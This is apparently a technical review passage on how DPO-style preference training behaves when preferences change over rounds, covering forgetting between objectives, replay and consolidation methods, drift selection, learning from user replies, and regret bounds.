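When each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the rewards from successive rounds add up. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this sum for training in stages of increasing difficulty, where the rewards are meant to accumulate. But if preferences reverse after the first round, then $r_2=-r_1$ and the two rewards cancel. The policy returns to its starting point $\pi_0$, although the best policy for the new preferences is proportional to $\pi_0e^{-r_1/\beta}$. This happens because the labels measure how much better one response is than another, not how far the policy still has to move.

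In the table, a policy starts with equal probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $\beta=1$. Annotators prefer $y_1$ 73 per cent of the time in the first round and 27 per cent afterwards. The last three columns give the policy's probability of answering $y_1$.

| Round | Annotators who prefer $y_1$ | Previous policy as reference, newest batch | Original reference, newest batch | Original reference, all batches |
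|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 42% |
| 4 | 27% | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 5 | 27% | 5% | 27% | 36% |

If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the policy reaches the new optimum one round late and then overshoots it. If the old preference had lasted for twelve rounds, the policy would need another twelve to return to its starting point. Under a constant reward, $N$ rounds are equivalent to one round with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/N$, so the KL penalty weakens each round. This is useful when the right answer never changes, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses it deliberately for tasks with checkable answers, where each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$.

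If the second batch contains no arithmetic questions, a policy retrained on only that batch from the original reference loses everything it learned about arithmetic in the first. This method looks ideal in the table because the table has only one prompt. Using the previous policy as the reference would keep the arithmetic preferences, and *φ-DPO* (2026) recommends it to guard against forgetting. However, *TPMM-DPO* points out that errors from noisy labels also carry over into later rounds.

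Retraining on all the batches keeps the old topics in the training data, but the policy adapts slowly because the old labels still influence training. Each round also takes more compute than the last. Twelve monthly rounds would process 78 batches, compared with 12 if each round used only the newest. Discounting the older labels, as non-stationary DPO does, helps the policy adapt faster but doesn't reduce the compute.

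In the ideal case, a reference proportional to $\pi_0^{1-\lambda}\pi_{t-1}^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, is a compromise between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{t-1}$. The accumulated reward becomes $r_t+\lambda r_{t-1}+\lambda^2r_{t-2}+\dots$, so the weight on each old reward is multiplied by $\lambda$ each round. This also weakens preferences on topics missing from the new batches.

### Training on one objective after another

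Because a policy uses the same parameters across topics, training on a new batch can also change its behaviour on prompts the batch doesn't contain. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on one objective and then another, using the policy from the first stage as the reference for the second.

The comparison covered four settings. Anthropic's dialogues supplied helpfulness and harmlessness, which come with different kinds of prompt. HelpSteer2 supplied verbosity and coherence, which can interfere with each other because extra detail affects how coherent an answer is. PKU-SafeRLHF also pairs helpfulness with harmlessness, but its harmlessness signal is much stronger. UltraFeedback supplied instruction following and honesty, which favour many of the same answers.

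After each stage, the researchers scored held-out pairs using implicit rewards relative to the original model, so that all the scores were on one scale. The margin is the average reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and an accuracy of 50 per cent means no overall change from the original model. The table shows the results for the first objective.

| Dataset and order | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Sum of separate effects | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
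|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmless, then helpful | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Anthropic: helpful, then harmless | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | 3.69 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU: harmless, then helpful | 14.07 | 16.93 | 15.39 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
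| PKU: helpful, then harmless | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.38 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | 14.35 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.33 | 13.11 | 12.80 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On Anthropic's dialogues, the preference trained first weakened in both orders. Helpfulness lost 69 per cent of its margin when it came first, and harmlessness lost 24 per cent. On UltraFeedback, the second stage strengthened what the model had learned in the first. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that sequential DPO has no single pattern of forgetting, and that the result depends on how the objectives relate, how strong their signals are and which is trained first.

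The "sum" column gives the margins expected if rewards add up. For example, training on helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.36, and adding that change to the 0.93 from harmlessness training gives 0.56. All eight sums are within 30 per cent of the observed margins, even though one pass over the data is far from the ideal case. Much of the apparent forgetting is therefore an effect the new objective would have had anyway. The formula is least accurate for coherence, where it predicts almost no loss but the margin fell by a fifth.

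Averages can hide changes in individual pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training while accuracy fell by 10 points, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on others. The researchers also measured the gap in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses, without a reference policy. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on Anthropic's dialogues, this gap grew for only 39 per cent of the helpfulness pairs, and it shrank most for the pairs that the policy had ranked most confidently. On UltraFeedback, the gap grew for about 80 per cent of pairs, and it grew most for the most confidently ranked ones.

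To find the cause, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The cosine of the angle between them was always between $-0.007$ and $0.028$, so they were almost perpendicular. The researchers consider this suggestive evidence against direct conflict. The evidence is weak because unrelated directions among 84 million trainable parameters are nearly always close to perpendicular, and noise in the gradients pushes the cosine towards zero. The fall in the harmlessness margin after helpfulness training alone is more direct evidence that those two objectives conflict. The study also scored only fixed responses, so it doesn't show how the policies' own answers changed.

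### Protecting what the policy has learned

Methods for continual learning try to prevent such losses. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options. A developer can replay old examples, restrict changes to important parameters, or add separate modules. Replay needs storage and may raise privacy problems, while separate modules make it harder for learning on one task to improve performance on another.

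*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines replay with a restriction on parameter changes, and uses pairwise preferences throughout. It keeps a buffer of old pairs and mixes them with each new batch. After each round, it adds a random 20 per cent of the new pairs to the buffer and drops the oldest if the buffer is full.

The loss concentrates on pairs that the policy hasn't learned. With $u$ for the DPO margin, it is

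$$
-\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)^2\log\sigma(u).
$$

DPO pushes 7 times as hard on a pair ranked wrongly by a margin of 2 as on one ranked correctly by the same margin, while the focused loss pushes about 220 times as hard. Replaying old pairs with the focused loss therefore strongly corrects the policy on pairs it has forgotten, while those it still ranks correctly hardly affect it.

The focused loss also fits a smaller margin than DPO when annotators disagree. If they prefer a response 88 per cent of the time, DPO fits a margin of 2, but the focused loss fits one of about 0.75, which predicts a preference rate of only 68 per cent. The margin stays small because each minority label strongly reduces it when the policy is confident.

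After training on a batch, LifeAlign edits the resulting parameter update before adding it to the model. Li and colleagues call this memory consolidation.

1. Break the update into components by singular value decomposition, which orders them by size. Keep the largest ones, enough to account for 90 per cent of the sum of squared singular values, and discard the rest as noise.
2. Split what remains into a part that lies along the directions of earlier updates and a part perpendicular to all of them.
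3. Halve the part along the earlier directions, keep the perpendicular part whole, and add the result to the parameters.

If the only earlier update was $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(-0.8,0.6)$, the policy receives $(-0.4,0.6)$. This protects the earlier update whether or not it should be kept. If a preference has reversed, the right update may be $(-1,0)$, and the method would apply only half of it. It would also halve an update that agreed with the earlier one.

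The experiments tested how well Qwen 2.5 7B retained what it had learned. The model trained on six datasets in turn, which covered helpfulness, harmlessness, factual accuracy and similar goals, and a language model then scored its answers on all six. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score from just after the model learns it to the end of training.

| Training | Final score | Backward transfer |
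|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 39.7 | $-9.2$ |
| With ordinary replay | 49.1 | $-6.7$ |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | $+1.3$ |
| All tasks together | 57.0 | |

LifeAlign matched training on all the tasks at once. Consolidation helped more than the focused loss. Adding consolidation to replay with the ordinary DPO loss raised the final score from 49.1 to 55.6, while switching to the focused loss without consolidation raised it to 51.8. LifeAlign still beat ordinary replay when the researchers reversed the order of the tasks. But each task also included supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so some of the forgetting in the other methods may come from that step. No task deliberately reversed the preferences taught by an earlier one, so the experiments don't show how well LifeAlign replaces an outdated preference.

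### Selecting the samples that show drift

Another approach is to test new data before learning from it. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) does this for a model with a separate adapter for each user. The data are texts the user wrote, not pairwise preferences, and the aim is to write as that user would now.

Let $p_{\text{base}}$ be the probability of a new text under the model without the adapter, and $p_{\text{user}}$ its probability with the current adapter, both averaged per token on the log scale. The drift score is

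$$
-\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{p_{\text{base}}}+\log p_{\text{base}} .
$$

The first term is high when the adapter makes the text less likely, a sign that the user has changed. The second is low for text that is improbable under the base model, which filters out gibberish. Take three texts with average log-probabilities of $-2$, $-2$ and $-6$ under the base model. If the adapter changes these to $-1.5$, $-2.3$ and $-6.5$, the scores are $-2.5$, $-1.7$ and $-5.5$. The second text ranks highest because it is fluent and the adapter makes it less likely.

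SPRInG updates the adapter on the 30 per cent of texts with the highest scores. It also keeps up to 50 texts that the adapter still predicts badly after the update. When the user makes a request, SPRInG retrieves the relevant ones and averages two sets of token probabilities, one computed with those texts in the prompt and one without.

Kim and Kim tested it on paper abstracts and product reviews, using texts from 100 users for each and dividing them into five periods. On abstracts, the overlap with the user's real text (ROUGE-1) was 0.324 after training on the selected 30 per cent, compared with 0.312 after training on a random 30 per cent and 0.300 after training on everything. On reviews, selection made almost no difference (0.313, compared with 0.312 for random texts). Adding the stored texts raised the score on abstracts to 0.351, a larger gain than selection gave.

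The score ranks texts within a batch, so it always selects 30 per cent of them, even if the user hasn't changed. It also can't distinguish lasting change from a one-off topic, as Kim and Kim acknowledge. A pairwise version could select new pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly, but it would also select mislabelled pairs.

### Learning from a user's replies

Users rarely compare two answers, but they often reply to one with a complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from these replies without pairs or labels. After the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and the user replies with $o$, the method adds $o$ to the prompt and recomputes the probability of every token in $y$. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$ and $p_i'$ the recomputed one, the training signal for that token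 is $\log(p_i'/p_i)$. If the user replies that an email should be more formal, "Hey" becomes less likely with the reply in the prompt, so training lowers its probability. An unrelated reply gives signals close to zero.

In one experiment, a simulated user reversed its preference after 250 interactions, for example from a concise, casual style to a detailed, professional one. Qwen3-4B quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. In another experiment, where the preference stayed the same, the trained model beat its starting version in over 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions. In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences over 1,500 interactions, 500 for each, and kept the earlier ones.

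Users can explain in a reply what was wrong with a response, which they can't do with a pairwise label. The training signal should also fade once the policy behaves as the user asks, because the reply then adds little information. That probably helps when preferences reverse, since DPO with a moving reference keeps adding reward for a preference the policy has already learned. But in the experiments, language models simulated the users and judged the results. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could steer the system towards unsafe behaviour, because the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from manipulation.

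Real replies may also be misleading. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small Qwen3 models that retrained every night on the day's apparently successful attempts at shopping and customer-service tasks. A failed shopping attempt and its successful retry formed a pair for DPO. Models that graded their own work improved and then got worse. A separate model that read the users' reactions counted polite thanks as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A more careful version kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but by day 60 it was no better than self-grading. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples had a rank correlation of $-0.81$ with the final result. Nobody's preferences changed in these runs, so repeated updates can ruin a policy through labelling errors alone.

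### Changes within one conversation

Preferences can also change during a conversation. Someone who said ten turns ago that they loved spicy food may now have a stomach ache. *DZ-TDPO* (Liao, 2025) trains a model to follow the latest statement without retraining it for each user. Without anyone comparing the responses, the method pairs a preferred response that suits the current turn with a rejected one from earlier in the history.

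For a pair at turn $t$ of a conversation with $T$ turns, the loss is

$$
-w\log\sigma\big(\beta_t(g_w-g_l)\big),\qquad w=e^{-(T-t)/\tau},\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0\big(1-(1-\alpha)w\big),
$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the log-ratios, and $\alpha$, below 1, sets how far $\beta$ falls for the latest turn. With $\tau=5$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta_0=0.1$, the current turn has a weight of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, while a turn five steps back has a weight of 0.37 and a $\beta$ of 0.08. Recent turns therefore count more, and the policy may move further from the reference policy on them.

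The decay time $\tau$ is shorter when the latest message resembles an earlier one, since that may signal an update. The paper includes a warning that decay would be slow for "I love apples" and "I do not love apples" because they are so similar, but this contradicts its formula, which makes decay fast for similar messages.

The second part of the method lowers the model's attention to conversation text in proportion to its distance from the current token. It exempts the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, so that the model keeps attending to them in a long conversation. Liao tested both parts on Phi-3.5-mini, with a language model as judge. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

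| Training | Win rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.1 |
| DPO | 45.8% | 102.3 |
| New loss only | 50.2% | 101.1 |
| New loss and attention change | 55.4% | 26.0 |

The attention change prevented the damage seen in DPO's high perplexity. Liao attributes that perplexity to DPO's fixed $\beta$, but the new loss varies $\beta$ and has almost the same perplexity. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the full method won only 50.8 per cent of comparisons. If a user changes their mind repeatedly, the model follows the latest message, and it may neglect a late correction to something said much earlier.

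### What theory can guarantee

How well any method can follow changing preferences depends on how much they change. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, prove bounds for a learner that adjusts a list of numbers, such as the weights on several reward components. In each of $T$ rounds it tries two nearby settings, $w_t^+$ and $w_t^-$, and learns only which one the user prefers. The user's loss function $f_t$ can change every round, but nobody chooses it in response to the learner's random choices. Regret compares the learner with any sequence of settings $u_1,\dots,u_T$ fixed in advance, including the best one for each round:

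$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{f_t(w_t^+)+f_t(w_t^-)}{2}\right]-\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(u_t)
=O\Big(T^{3/4}\sqrt{1+P_T/D}\Big).
$$

$P_T$ is the total distance that the comparison sequence moves, and $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed settings. The learner doesn't need to know $P_T$ in advance. It perturbs the current setting in a random direction, compares the two sides, and moves towards the winner.

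If the target is fixed, the average regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The average still falls to zero with a moving target, provided $P_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. If a user's preferences reverse completely every 100 rounds, $P_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The proof requires convex losses, meaning that the loss at the midpoint of two settings is never higher than the average of their losses. It also requires a known relation between small differences in loss and the probability of each choice, which the Bradley–Terry model provides. A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, and the bound's constant grows with the number of parameters. The result therefore suits a developer who tunes a few settings for each user, but it gives no guarantee for DPO on a whole network.

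Low regret may not mean that the learner has learned the user's preferences accurately, either. *PREFER* (2026), which personalises review summaries, proves a similar bound that depends on how much one user's preferences vary, but notes that the bound doesn't establish how closely the learned preferences match the real ones.
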